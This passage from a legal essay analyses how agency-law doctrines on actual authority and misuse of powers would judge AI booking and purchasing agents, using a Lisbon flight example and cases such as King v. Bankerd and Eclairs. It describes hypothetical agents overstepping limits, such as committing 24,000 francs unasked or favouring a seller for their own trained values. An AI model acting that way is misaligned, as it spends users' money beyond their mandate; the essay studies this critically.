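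In a harder case, the owner gives the agent $100,000 to spend on animals "as you see fit", then complains, "That assortment won't draw crowds." This complaint fails because the owner left the choice to the agent and took the risk that it would choose badly. But if the agent bought snakes, the owner may say, "You know I refuse to exhibit snakes." This is a valid complaint even though snakes are animals and the agent did see fit to buy them, because an agent that knows about the refusal can't reasonably believe that the owner wants snakes.

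So disappointment is the principal's risk, but disregard of an aim that the agent knew about, or that was evident, is not. A dispute body could apply this in four steps:

1. Identify the aim, or the aversion, that the principal says the action defeated.
2. Check that the agent knew of it when it acted, or that it was evident from the instruction and the other facts of which the agent had notice.
3. Decide whether the action defeated the aim or only served it less well than another choice would have.
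4. Check whether the principal knowingly accepted the result anyway, for example by approving a finished order that showed it.

The third step explains why the complaint about crowds fails. Any menagerie owner wants visitors, and the agent surely knew that, but it was trying to attract them and misjudged what people would pay to see. If it had spent all $100,000 on moles, which stay underground, the owner would have a better argument. (A bad choice can still breach the agent's separate duty of care, so the owner might recover some money even though the agent had authority to buy.)

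Purpose can matter even for the instruction about horses. Suppose the agent buys a zebra. If the owner wanted no more horses because the stables were full, the zebra is a problem. If the reason was that visitors had grown tired of horses, a zebra may be a good addition to the menagerie.

FBT Gibbons describes a manager who tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its substitution rule and spending threshold. The firm argues that staying within those limits does not show that the instruction covered the purchase.

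The four steps help narrow this dispute. A substitute that doesn't fit the printer defeats an obvious aim, while one that prints slightly paler than the usual brand is only disappointing. The overnight charge is reasonable if the printer was about to run out, and hard to defend if the agent could see six cartridges in the stock list. If the company buys only from approved sellers and the agent had the list of them, buying from the new seller is much like the snake example.

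### Giving away the house

Phrases like "as you see fit" are common in powers of attorney, and courts have often had to decide how much they authorize. The Supreme Court of Maryland's *King v. Bankerd* (1985) concerned a man who left the family home in 1968. In 1975 he signed a document allowing a lawyer, King, to "convey, grant, bargain and/or sell" the house on whatever terms seemed best to King. His wife, who was living in the house and maintaining it, later asked King to transfer her husband's share to her. King wrote to the husband at least three times without success. In 1978 he gave her the share for nothing, and she sold the house for $62,500.

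The court held that King had no authority to give the house away, even though a gift is one way to "convey" a house and the document left the terms to him. A broad power over property includes the power to make gifts only if the document expressly grants it, it follows necessarily from the other powers, or the circumstances show that the parties clearly intended it. The judges quoted Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century authority on agency, who wrote that discretion cannot justify acts that "would defeat, and not promote, the apparent end or purpose" of the power.

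King said he believed Bankerd no longer cared about the house and might even be dead. The court replied that this belief explained why King made the gift, but was not evidence that Bankerd had meant to allow it. An agent's belief about its principal's wishes has to rest on something the principal conveyed. Bankerd had conveyed that he still cared about the house, since the letter he returned with the signed document discussed what would happen to the property if he outlived his wife.

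An AI agent could easily reason like King. Suppose a user asks it to "sort out my old laptop", and it offers the laptop to the user's brother because the user hasn't switched it on for a year. The agent would do better to ask the user first. A 1996 bill in the Maryland General Assembly proposed a formal version of this, in which someone holding a power of attorney would petition a court for permission to make a gift.

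Courts are stricter still when the agent benefits. In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), a solicitor with power to draw cheques on his client's account used one to pay for his own car. The House of Lords held that an attorney cannot make gifts of the principal's property, to himself or anyone else, without a clear power to do so.

DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why a general grant of discretion does not cover self-dealing. A principal and agent can agree on the scope of a task while leaving many outcomes open, and neither has to tell the other everything. But to consent to disloyalty, the principal must agree to a particular act, or to a type of act they could reasonably expect, after the agent has disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly with the principal. If the menagerie agent spent part of the $100,000 on its own elderly elephant, the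 words "as you see fit" would not protect the agent, even if the price was fair. Likewise, a setting that lets an AI agent choose "any suitable seller" is not consent to a secret commission.

An operator may answer that it was never the user's agent. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, in which travellers bid for hotel rooms on a website that kept the difference between their bid and the room rate without telling them. The travellers argued that a travel agent may not keep a secret profit, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2013 because they had not shown that Priceline was their agent. An AI agent that takes instructions during a task and buys in the user's name looks more like an agent than a site selling from its own inventory does, but an operator with well-drafted terms will still try the argument.

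### Using a power for the wrong purpose

English law has a separate rule for people who act within the wording of a power but use it for something it was not meant for. Lawyers used to call this "fraud on a power", which is misleading. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker explained that the person need not have been dishonest. It is enough that they used the power for a purpose that the document creating it does not justify.

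The rule began with trusts and now also applies to company directors. In the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the board of an oil company believed that two shareholders, who held 39% of the shares between them, were secretly working together to take control of it cheaply. The company's articles allowed the board to suspend the votes on any shares if it had asked who had an interest in them and had reasonable cause to believe that the answer was false. The board asked, disbelieved the answers and suspended the votes six days before a general meeting. One of the shareholders had publicly opposed five of the resolutions to be voted on there.

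The trial judge accepted that the directors had reasonable cause to disbelieve the answers and honestly wanted to help the company, so the board had met the conditions in the articles. But he found that its primary purpose was to influence the vote, and he set the restrictions aside. The Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one, but the Supreme Court restored his decision because the power was meant for dealing with missing information and the board had used it to win a vote.

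The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Bermuda and some other jurisdictions, applied the rule to much broader wording in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022). Two brothers who had founded a Taiwanese plastics group set up two Bermuda trusts on the same day in 2001. One was for their children and later descendants. The other had no individual beneficiaries and existed to support the business and good causes.

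The trustee of the family trust could add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary. In 2005, with the brothers' support, it added the trustee of the other trust, excluded the entire family and transferred all the assets to that trustee. The assets were worth about $560 million by the time of the appeal in Bermuda.

The judges agreed that the wording covered the trustee's action, since the deed defined "person" broadly enough to include a trustee. They still held the transfer void, because the power was meant to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries and the trustee had used it to remove them all.

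### How the judges found the purpose

Neither document stated the purpose of the power. In *Eclairs*, Lord Sumption said that a court infers the purpose from the problem the provision was meant to deal with, and identifies that problem from the provision's terms, their effect and the business context. JKX's board could suspend votes only if information was missing or apparently false, and the restrictions ended automatically seven days after the company received the information. A general weapon against takeovers would not have these limits. Lord Sumption found three related purposes: to make the shareholder answer, to protect the company and other shareholders from deciding in ignorance, and to penalise the refusal. He did not count influencing the vote as a purpose, although it was a likely side effect.

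In *Grand View*, the judges considered the whole deed and the circumstances in which the brothers set up the trust. The deed gave whatever remained after 100 years to the same descendants. The brothers had also created a separate trust for their wider aims, which suggested that this one was for the family. The trustee relied heavily on the word "any", but the judges could explain the power's breadth as a way to let the trustee add a widow, a stepchild or a charity to which a beneficiary felt an obligation, since nobody could list all of those in advance.

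This reasoning applies well to software permissions. A user who wants an agent to find one invoice may have to give it permission to "read and send email" because the email service offers no narrower setting. Granting that permission does not show that the user wanted the agent to email their boss.

But one part of the method doesn't carry over to agents. The Privy Council treated a power's purpose as fixed at the date of the deed, so the brothers' later wishes could not change it. Beneficiaries and trustees need that certainty, but DeMott explains that an agent has to interpret its instructions in light of what the principal wants when the agent acts. If the Lisbon user writes on Tuesday that the talk is off and they are going only for the dinner on the 15th, the purpose of the trip has changed.

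### Going beyond a power and misusing it

JKX's board would have exceeded its power if it had suspended the votes of a shareholder to whom it had never sent a question, whatever its reason. Whether a board misuses a power it does have depends on its reason, so two boards could suspend the same votes on the same evidence, one properly and the other improperly.

The legal results can also differ. An act beyond a power normally has no effect. Lawyers disagree on whether an act that misuses a power is void from the start or only voidable, meaning it stands until someone with the right to object has it set aside. In *Grand View* both sides accepted that the transfer was void, so the judges did not have to decide the question.

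Cases are harder to judge when directors have both proper and improper purposes. Under the usual test in company law, a court can set aside a decision if its main purpose was improper. Sumption thought a court should identify the main purpose by asking whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Only one other judge fully agreed, and the other three left the question for a future case. Sumption's test could have changed the result in JKX, because the trial judge thought the board would almost certainly have suspended the votes even without the improper purpose, but the company had not argued this in time.

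The distinction between excess and misuse matters less to a principal and an agent than to third parties. An agent has no actual authority whether it exceeds its power or uses it for an end it knows the principal doesn't share. The car dealer in *Reckitt* had to repay the money because the form of the cheque showed that it belonged to the client. In *Hambro v Burnand* (1904), an agent at Lloyd's had written authority to underwrite insurance and used it for his own ends, and the principals were bound because the other party did not know this. The airline that sold the Lisbon ticket is in the same position as that other party, since it knew nothing of the talk.

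### Why the misuse rule fits software awkwardly

The UK Supreme Court called the test for misuse "necessarily subjective", because it depends on what the decision-makers were trying to do. Directors can testify about their aims and face cross-examination. A language model may have no motive in the relevant sense, and the reasons it writes down are poor evidence of what influenced its choice.

The rule works better when the improper purpose belongs to the operator. If the operator set up its agent to favour a seller that pays commission, the operator's contracts and internal messages may show why. Sumption's test for mixed motives is also easier to apply to software, because an operator that has kept the right records can rerun a purchase without the commission. Nobody could rerun JKX's board meeting without the directors' wish to defeat the two shareholders.

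Nothing in the Lisbon case suggests that the agent had a purpose other than the user's. It was apparently trying to get the user to the conference and overlooked the talk. An agent that pursues the right aim honestly but carelessly has not misused its power as these cases define misuse, so the user would lose if this were the only rule. Agency law is more demanding because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and an honest oversight can be unreasonable.

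A dispute body can therefore use the courts' method of finding an aim without having to find a bad motive. It can then apply section 2.02 of the Restatement to decide whether a reasonable agent would have recognised that aim. Under this approach, motive matters mainly when the operator stood to gain from the choice.

### The case for literal reading

There are good reasons to hold users to their words. An operator that knows it will be judged by the form can set its prices and design its product accordingly. A user who regrets a purchase can nearly always find a purpose it failed to serve, and may come to believe they had that purpose in mind all along. The Lisbon user could also have prevented the dispute by adding "I speak at 10:00 on the 14th".

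The majority in the Court of Appeal made similar points in *Eclairs*. The articles set no limit on the purposes for which the board could suspend votes, and the shareholders could have ended the suspension by telling the truth. Boards also use such powers during fast-moving takeover battles, so the majority thought the drafters were unlikely to have wanted a detailed inquiry into the directors' minds.

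Sumption disagreed on each point. He thought the purpose of a power was usually obvious from its context and effect. Even a truthful shareholder could lose its votes, because a board can reasonably but wrongly believe that an answer is false. He also saw no practical obstacle to examining the directors' purposes. The shareholders had sued the day before the meeting, and the judge heard the case within seven weeks and decided it within three months. He thought the rule was most useful in takeover battles, because directors are then most tempted to use whatever powers they have.

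Seven weeks is still a long time in a dispute about a 389-euro flight, so his last answer helps less here. But the worry about regret is weaker than it looks, because the four steps let a user rely only on an aim that was evident before the agent acted. The user also has to show that the action defeated that aim, so the menagerie owner with the dull animals loses on either reading.

The argument that the user could have said more has some force when the missing fact is unusual, but much less when the fact seems too obvious to mention, such as that a traveller in Berlin wants to leave from Berlin. People use agents partly so that they don't have to list such things. If users bore the risk of every condition they left unstated, a careful request for a flight would be very long, and few people would bother to delegate. In the Lisbon case, the agent could also have added a line, because it drafted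 the form.

Literal reading can also leave doubt, because the user's sentence and the form have different meanings and someone has to choose between them. But purposive reading makes results harder to predict. The operator can reasonably be made to bear that uncertainty, since it can often remove the doubt by having its agent ask a question.

There are several situations in which literal reading should prevail:

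- A third party saw only the words and had no reason to doubt them.
- A verifier has to reach the same answer as other verifiers within seconds.
- The principal asked for exact execution, as in "book seat 14C on the 09:10 and nothing else".
- The product is plainly a simple tool, such as a script that buys a ticket whenever the fare drops below 400 euros.

Literal reading also protects principals. An agent that can appeal to the purpose of its instructions has a ready excuse for exceeding them, and an AI agent can produce a plausible one in a moment. A dispute body should therefore be more willing to use purpose to narrow an agent's authority than to widen it.

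### Was the aim Lisbon, the conference or the talk?

The result of a purposive reading can depend on how generally one describes the purpose, and an advocate can usually find a description that suits the client. The 13:00 flight served the user's purpose well if that was to be in Lisbon, but it was useless if the purpose was to give the talk.

Both *Eclairs* and *Grand View* involved this problem. JKX argued that its power existed to defend the company against people who hid their intentions, which would have covered suspending the votes. The trustee in *Grand View* argued that its power was for adding or excluding anyone it thought fit, guided by what the brothers wanted. In each case the party that had used the power described its purpose broadly, and the judges adopted a narrower description based on the document and its setting.

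A very narrow description of the user's purpose can excuse as much of what an agent does as a very broad one. An operator would be happy with "be in Lisbon between 14 and 16 May", which leaves out nearly everything the user cared about. "Advance the user's career" is so broad that it could justify booking a different conference in Vienna with a better audience.

| Possible aim | Did the 13:00 flight serve it? | What the agent had to go on |
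|---|---|---|
| Be in Lisbon | Yes | The form and the sentence |
| Attend the conference | Partly, as the user missed the first morning | The sentence |
| Give the talk | No | The calendar |
| Advance the user's career | Anyone's guess | Nothing specific |

A sensible rule is to use the most specific aim that the evidence supports and that the agent knew or should have known. Several kinds of evidence can help to fix it:

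- **The user's own words.** The user named the conference, so "be in Lisbon" is too general.
- **The limits in the request.** The dates match the conference, which suggests that the trip had no other purpose. If the user had asked for 12–20 May, a holiday would be a fair guess as well.
- **What the user arranged separately.** The second trust in *Grand View* helped to show what the first was for. A separate request to plan a beach weekend in June would suggest that the user was not going to Lisbon for the beach.
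- **What would have made the trip pointless.** If the organisers had cancelled the conference, the user would presumably have stayed at home. If they had cancelled only the talk, the user might still have gone.

The last kind of evidence suggests that the user who requested the Lisbon flight wanted both to attend the conference and to speak at it. The Privy Council accepted that a power may have more than one proper purpose, and the same is surely true of a request for a flight. A flight that lets the user attend but not speak is not acceptable merely because it is of some use, at least if the agent could have served both aims for 396 euros.

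This evidence should also come from before the booking, since a user who missed the talk will naturally say the trip was about the talk.

### Departing from the words to serve the aim

Sometimes an agent can serve the purpose of an instruction only by breaking it. Suppose an officer tells a courier to hand a message to a particular general, and the courier arrives to find that the enemy has captured the general. Obeying the instruction literally would mean carrying the message into the enemy's camp. The officer evidently wanted the commander of those troops to have it, so the courier should give it to whoever has taken command of them.

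Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, an agent may depart from the principal's instructions if the circumstances justify assuming that the principal would approve if they knew the facts. The agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. The courier can't consult the officer during a battle, so he need not wait.

The first half of the rule makes the agent consider what this principal would approve of, not what the agent thinks is best for them. The second half prevents the agent from acting on a guess when it could get an answer. King would have failed both, because he had no good evidence that Bankerd would approve of the gift, and he was in no hurry, since the couple had lived apart for years.

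In the version of the flight example where only the 405-euro flight arrives in time for the talk, most users would happily pay the extra 5 euros, so the agent satisfies the first half of section 665. It should then message the user and wait for a reply. If the user is on a long flight without internet access, only one seat is left and the agent can't hold it, the agent may have grounds to book without waiting.

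The case for exceeding a spending limit gets weaker as the excess grows, and not only because the loss is larger. A user who sets a limit of 400 euros may have only 400 euros, or an employer who won't reimburse more. It is easier to justify waking someone who said "never wake me before seven" when there is a fire in the kitchen, since the instruction plainly wasn't about fires.

A signed mandate makes most of this hypothetical. AP2's credential provider would reject a payment of 405 euros under a 400-euro limit, however good the agent's reasons. The user would then have to approve the purchase, as section 665 normally already requires. The check causes a problem only in the rare emergency when nobody can reach the user.

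The evening flight on 13 May needs less justification. It conflicts with the form but probably not with the user's sentence, which gave the conference dates. The agent would therefore be correcting its own drafting mistake, and should ask the user to approve a new form.

### Lisbon with the calendar, and without it

On the original facts, the agent could read the calendar. The user says the aim was to give the talk at 10:00 on 14 May. The agent had notice of the talk, or at least should have checked the calendar once the user named a conference. The flight defeated that aim because it landed three hours after the talk began.

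The operator's best argument, at the fourth step, is that the user approved a form that limited travel to 14–16 May. But the user approved a range of dates and never saw an arrival time of 13:00, and the form did not oblige the agent to book a useless flight. If no flight within those dates would arrive in time, the agent should have told the user and asked for different dates. The booking was therefore probably outside the agent's actual authority, and the user has a good claim against the operator, although the airline can keep the fare.

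One objection is that this penalizes operators for connecting their agents to calendars. Some may respond by offering agents that can see less. But an agent without the calendar would have to ask more questions to do the job well, and users who dislike answering them would have a reason to choose a competitor.

Suppose the user never connected the calendar and did not mention the talk. The agent knew only that the user wanted to attend a conference on 14–16 May. A flight on the 14th fits the wording whether 14–16 May are the conference dates or the travel dates. The user loses most of the first day's programme but can attend the rest, so the flight is a poor choice but still useful. The talk does not pass the second step, because the agent did not know about it.

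The booking was then probably within the mandate. A careful agent might still have asked when the user needed to arrive, and the user could argue that the operator was careless not to build in that question. That claim would be about the quality of the service, and the user would need to show that a competent booking agent normally asks.

The user could still win without the calendar if the agent had booked the flight that landed at 23:30 on 16 May. That flight met all three constraints on the form, but the word "conference" was enough to show that it was useless.

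## Whose reading sets the standard

The user and the operator could agree on every fact in the Lisbon case and still disagree about whether the agent should have understood that the flight had to land before 10:00. A dispute body needs to know whose understanding to compare with the agent's. It could choose this user, a sensible human assistant, an outsider, other AI agents on the market, or a language model the parties have named. Section 2.02 of the Restatement points to a reasonable person in the agent's position, but it was written with human agents in mind.

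### Software and reasonable belief

The Restatement's drafters considered software and excluded it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes their comment: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later and that the comment cites only one article in support. Some scholars would apply agency law more fully as software becomes more autonomous. Others think this is backwards, because agency law presumes an agent that can bear responsibility, and the hardest cases are those in which the software acts beyond anyone's control.

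Belief is the harder part of "reasonable belief" to apply to software. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still working on this. But a dispute body can decide whether a reading was reasonable without knowing what happened inside the model. For the belief itself, it could treat the model as knowing whatever input is recorded in the log.

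Legal writers disagree about how much of agency law to carry over to AI agents. Kolt uses it to analyze them, without deciding whether it applies directly, and expects that they will have to interpret instructions much as human agents do. Kolt also suggests training "humble" agents, which remain uncertain about what their principals want and so are more likely to ask.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers can then pursue those goals by other means, such as the interfaces through which agents reach merchants. Desai and Riedl oppose applying the law directly, partly because the threat of a penalty does not deter software. They also worry that companies would try to escape liability by treating an agent as independent. In 2024, Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot, which had given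 a customer wrong information about a fare, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Wu offers a simpler solution, which is to treat the operator as the agent and the software as its means of doing the work. A travel firm can't defend itself against a claim by blaming its filing system. The question is then what a firm with this instruction and access to this calendar should have understood. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes a related proposal to use observable features of a system as evidence of intent, foresight and care without making the system a legal person.

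### What this user meant

The user will want their own meaning to be the standard, since they are paying for the flight. The Restatement gives them some support, because it requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants. Computer scientists have a similar aim. Desai and Riedl describe the alignment problem as the gap between a person's "true preferences" and the objective they manage to specify.

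The evidence of what the user meant would be their messages, past trips and testimony. But what they meant can't be the only test, because an agent can't know a meaning the user kept private. Livingston's agents won even though he had meant a single cargo of sugar.

The user's meaning sets the standard if the agent knew it, which will probably be true more often as AI agents remember more about their users. Suppose a user asks for a "quiet" hotel and rejects four suggestions because each has a bar downstairs. By the fifth suggestion, the agent knows what "quiet" means to this user and should be judged by that meaning, even if a stranger would read the word differently.

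### What a human assistant would have understood

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues for a human benchmark. American law already judges conduct in nearly every area by what a reasonable person would have done, and AI systems are entering fields where human behaviour has set the norm. Users also tend to write as if a reasonable person will read their instructions. Someone who types "get me to the conference" expects the agent to understand it as a colleague would.

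Desai and Riedl illustrate the test with a version of their delivery example that stresses urgency and sets no price limit. An assistant who chooses the most expensive courier probably has authority, because a reasonable person who knew the same things could have made that choice. A blind expert report would be good evidence of whether an action meets this standard.

It is hard to judge an AI agent by the standard of a human assistant because the two often know different things. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that a human benchmark sets too low a bar, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. For example, few human assistants booking dinner for six would search two years of email to find out whether a guest is allergic to shellfish, but an AI agent with access to the inbox could do it in seconds.

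An AI agent should therefore meet a higher standard for looking things up, because it is hard to excuse skipping a search that takes seconds. Section 8.08 of the Restatement already requires an agent with special skills or knowledge to act with the care that fits them. That section concerns the duty of care, not authority, but the same reasoning helps to decide what a reasonable agent would have noticed.

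This has limits. A user who connected their inbox so that the agent could find travel confirmations may not want it to read letters from their doctor before it books a restaurant. More data also doesn't always help the agent know the user better. A human assistant who has worked for their boss for ten years may know that the boss always agrees to 6 a.m. flights and always regrets it, even though no email mentions the regret.

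Extra information should also affect what the agent has to notice more than it affects what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent learns from the inbox that the user dreams of moving to Lisbon, it is still not allowed to put down a deposit on a flat there.

### What an outsider would have understood

The outsider's reading is the right standard for apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, applies it to a business that refused to honour a code its chatbot had given a customer. The test is what the business had led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not what the chatbot's scripts allowed. Because the evidence is limited to what the outsider could see, these disputes stay fairly short.

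Between the user and the operator, a standard based on an outsider's reading leaves out too much context. An outsider who reads "San José" doesn't know about the week spent discussing Costa Rica.

### What other AI agents would have understood

Section 8.08 compares an agent with others in similar circumstances, and the closest comparison for an AI agent is another AI agent. This standard is also easy to test. A dispute body could give the Lisbon request, the calendar and the list of flights to ten competing booking agents. If nine chose the evening flight, the operator would struggle to defend the 13:00 one. The test should use products that were available at the time of the booking, since newer ones may do much better.

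Desai and Riedl suggest that legislators could build on tests like this by giving companies that pass rigorous benchmarks a safe harbour, meaning protection from some kinds of liability. They think avoiding conflicts of interest may be a clear enough requirement that companies can design for it and then prove they have met it.

But all ten agents might ignore the calendar. Every model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests often missed unstated requirements, so a purely comparative standard would have excused many failures by 2025 models.

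Courts have rejected the excuse of following common practice in other industries. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand decided the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, one of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. According to the legal publication Lawfare, negligence law usually requires reasonable care, and customary care replaces that standard only in special circumstances.

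Diamantis proposes that an AI is reasonable at a task if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems that do that task, a definition quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He expects this standard to rise as AI improves. The invented figures below show how that could happen, and how it could go wrong. Each row covers 10,000 bookings, and a failure is a booking that is useless to the traveller.

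| Who makes the bookings | AI failure rate | Human failure rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by AI, 9,000 by people | 3% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 9,000 by AI, 1,000 by people | 0.5% | 1% | 0.55% |
| 9,000 by AI, 1,000 by people | 4% | 1% | 3.7% |

An agent that fails 0.8% of the time is reasonable in the first row but negligent in the second, because its competitors have improved. In the third row, AI agents have taken over most of the work and share a serious fault, so an agent that fails 3.5% of the time counts as reasonable, although people fail less than a third as often. Diamantis's standard is also about rates of harm, so it can't show whether a particular booking was within the mandate.

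Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would judge the design of the product instead of its output. Most judges and juries lack the expertise to say whether an AI's output was reasonable, but they can see whether it had a confirmation step. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard has four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how certain it is when it gives advice that someone may rely on.
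- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- The company keeps tamper-evident logs.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a commitment of that size, and that the developer or operator may be liable if nothing in the system required the agent to check first.

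The Lisbon operator might fail this test too. Buying a non-refundable ticket is irreversible, and the user confirmed only a list of limits, not the flight. But the standard is meant for tort liability and doesn't help much with interpreting an instruction, since an agent could have all four features and still misread "14–16 May".

Comparisons with other AI agents are probably fairest when they set a minimum standard. If most competing agents would have opened the calendar, this agent should have too, even if a busy human assistant might have forgotten. If none would have opened it, the operator should still have to show that a sensible human with the same access could have made the same choice.

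### What a named model would have understood

The operator's terms could provide that a specific version of a language model determines what a request meant. This would be cheap enough for a dispute over 389 euros, and both sides could test wording on the model in advance. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, made a more modest suggestion in 2024: that courts might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words.

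To use this standard, a dispute body would need the exact model version, the settings, the question and all the information the model should be given. The choice of information can decide the case, because a model given only the form will probably approve the 13:00 flight, while one also given the calendar probably won't. Someone therefore still has to decide what the agent knew or should have known.

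A reference model may also share the agent's faults. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that buys a phonograph for $350 when another seller has the same one for $300. It prefers the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. A reference model with similar training might approve the purchase, although the user never mentioned animals. And if the operator chooses the model, it can adjust its agent until the model approves of nearly everything the agent does. How closely models' readings match people's also matters a good deal.

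### The labs' published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents are useful evidence of what the companies consider competent conduct.

*Claude's Constitution*, an Anthropic document (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that Claude should work out what people are asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the person's unstated standards.

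The constitution's list of good professional habits includes staying within the scope of what people have asked for and authorised. It suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude's situation differs. This is close to the human assistant standard, but allows for the differences between people and software.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. When instructions conflict, it should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, a model should also stay within an agreed scope of autonomy.

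Both documents help the Lisbon user. An agent that checks the dates and ignores the talk has read the request too literally. (Booking a better conference in Vienna would be too liberal.)

It is less clear that users may rely on the documents as promises. Few users have read them, and those who haven't can hardly claim to have relied on them. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to ordinary readers. The operator may also be a different company from the one that wrote the rules. For example, a travel firm that builds a booking agent on someone else's model has its own terms of service, which probably disclaim perfect performance.

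The rules don't always put the user first, either. Desai and Riedl examined the Model Spec of February 2025, which ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. In one of its examples, a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant properly steers the customer towards the shop's own. Desai and Riedl conclude that if the assistant were an agent in the legal sense, it would be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

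Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users as Claude's "principals". It may also give Claude supplementary guidelines, for example on tool integrations, and Claude should generally put these guidelines before ordinary helpfulness. A user who has read only Claude's constitution might not know about them.

The companies can also change their rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, includes the objection that OpenAI had not committed to publishing the full text in future, so it could later keep the real rules secret without breaking a promise.

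A dispute body can still treat the developer's rules like a company's staff manual, as evidence of whether the agent acted reasonably. Courts usually treat industry standards in a similar way, and whether someone followed one rarely settles the question of fault by itself. If the Lisbon agent broke its developer's rule against reading requests too literally, the operator will find it harder to argue that the agent's reading was reasonable, even if the user had never heard of the rule.

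The operator can't use the same document to widen the mandate. Actual authority comes from what the user conveyed, and a lab's view that agents should fill in details does not mean this user agreed to any particular detail. The exception is a rule the user knew about and relied on when choosing their words, as with the confirmation step in the egg purchase.

### Lisbon with one fact changed

Most of these standards give the same result on the original facts. Their results differ if the talk was never in the calendar and the only record of it is an old email from the organisers in a large inbox that the agent can search.

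| Whose reading | Talk in the calendar | Talk only in the old email |
|---|---|---|
| This user's | Outside the mandate | Outside |
| A human assistant's | Outside | Probably within |
| An outsider's, such as the airline's | Within | Within |
| Other AI agents' | Outside, if they check calendars | Outside, if they search inboxes |
| A named model's | Outside, if it sees the calendar | Depends on whether it sees the email |

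A human assistant could be forgiven for missing the email, though a good one might have asked when the user needed to arrive. An AI agent could have searched the inbox for the conference's name in a few seconds, and the user had already given it access. It is a close question whether the agent should have run that search, and the user's best evidence that it should have would be that competing agents do so before they book.

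## How people and language models read instructions

The choice between these standards matters only where the readers would disagree. Researchers have measured how much ordinary people, lawyers and language models differ when reading the same text. The texts were mostly rules, contracts and insurance policies, and seldom requests to an agent.

### The babysitter and the credit card

A parent going away for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court used this example in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about cancelling student loans. *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes it.

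Barrett accepted that the trip might fit the instruction literally, but highly doubted that it fit a reasonable understanding of the instruction. Permission to spend money on fun normally covers ice cream or the cinema, and a parent who wanted to allow much more would say so. Context could change her answer, for example if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter.

Barrett's other example uses the language of agency law. A grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock sends a clerk to the orchard to buy more. In a passage quoted by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, Barrett wrote that the clerk "does not have actual authority to buy 1,000".

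Barrett was defending the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that it gave the executive an extraordinary power. Notice & Comment, another legal blog, points out that the babysitter example depends on the empirical claim that people speak clearly when they let an agent do something high-stakes.

In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) tested the claim by asking ordinary Americans about the babysitter story. Most did not think the trip violated the parent's instruction. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog discussed the survey. Its author, a defender of the major questions doctrine, had argued that people ordinarily expect clearer authorisation for a broad power than for a narrow one.

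The survey weakens the case for treating an expensive act as unauthorised simply because the instruction was general, since it is hard to call an agent's reading unreasonable if most people share it. But someone can think that the babysitter obeyed the instruction and still think she should have phoned before booking a hotel. The survey also doesn't show who respondents thought should pay for the trip.

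Barrett may have misjudged what other people would think, which is a common mistake. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* that people who read a contract tend to overestimate how many others would agree with their interpretation. The Lisbon user and the operator may each sincerely believe that any sensible person would read "14–16 May" their way.

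The U.S. Supreme Court considered another general grant of power in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that a statute allowing the President to "regulate … importation" in an emergency did not authorise his tariffs. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of the Chief Justice's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. In those parts, he based the doctrine partly on "a practical understanding of legislative intent", which is close to Barrett's reasoning about the parent.

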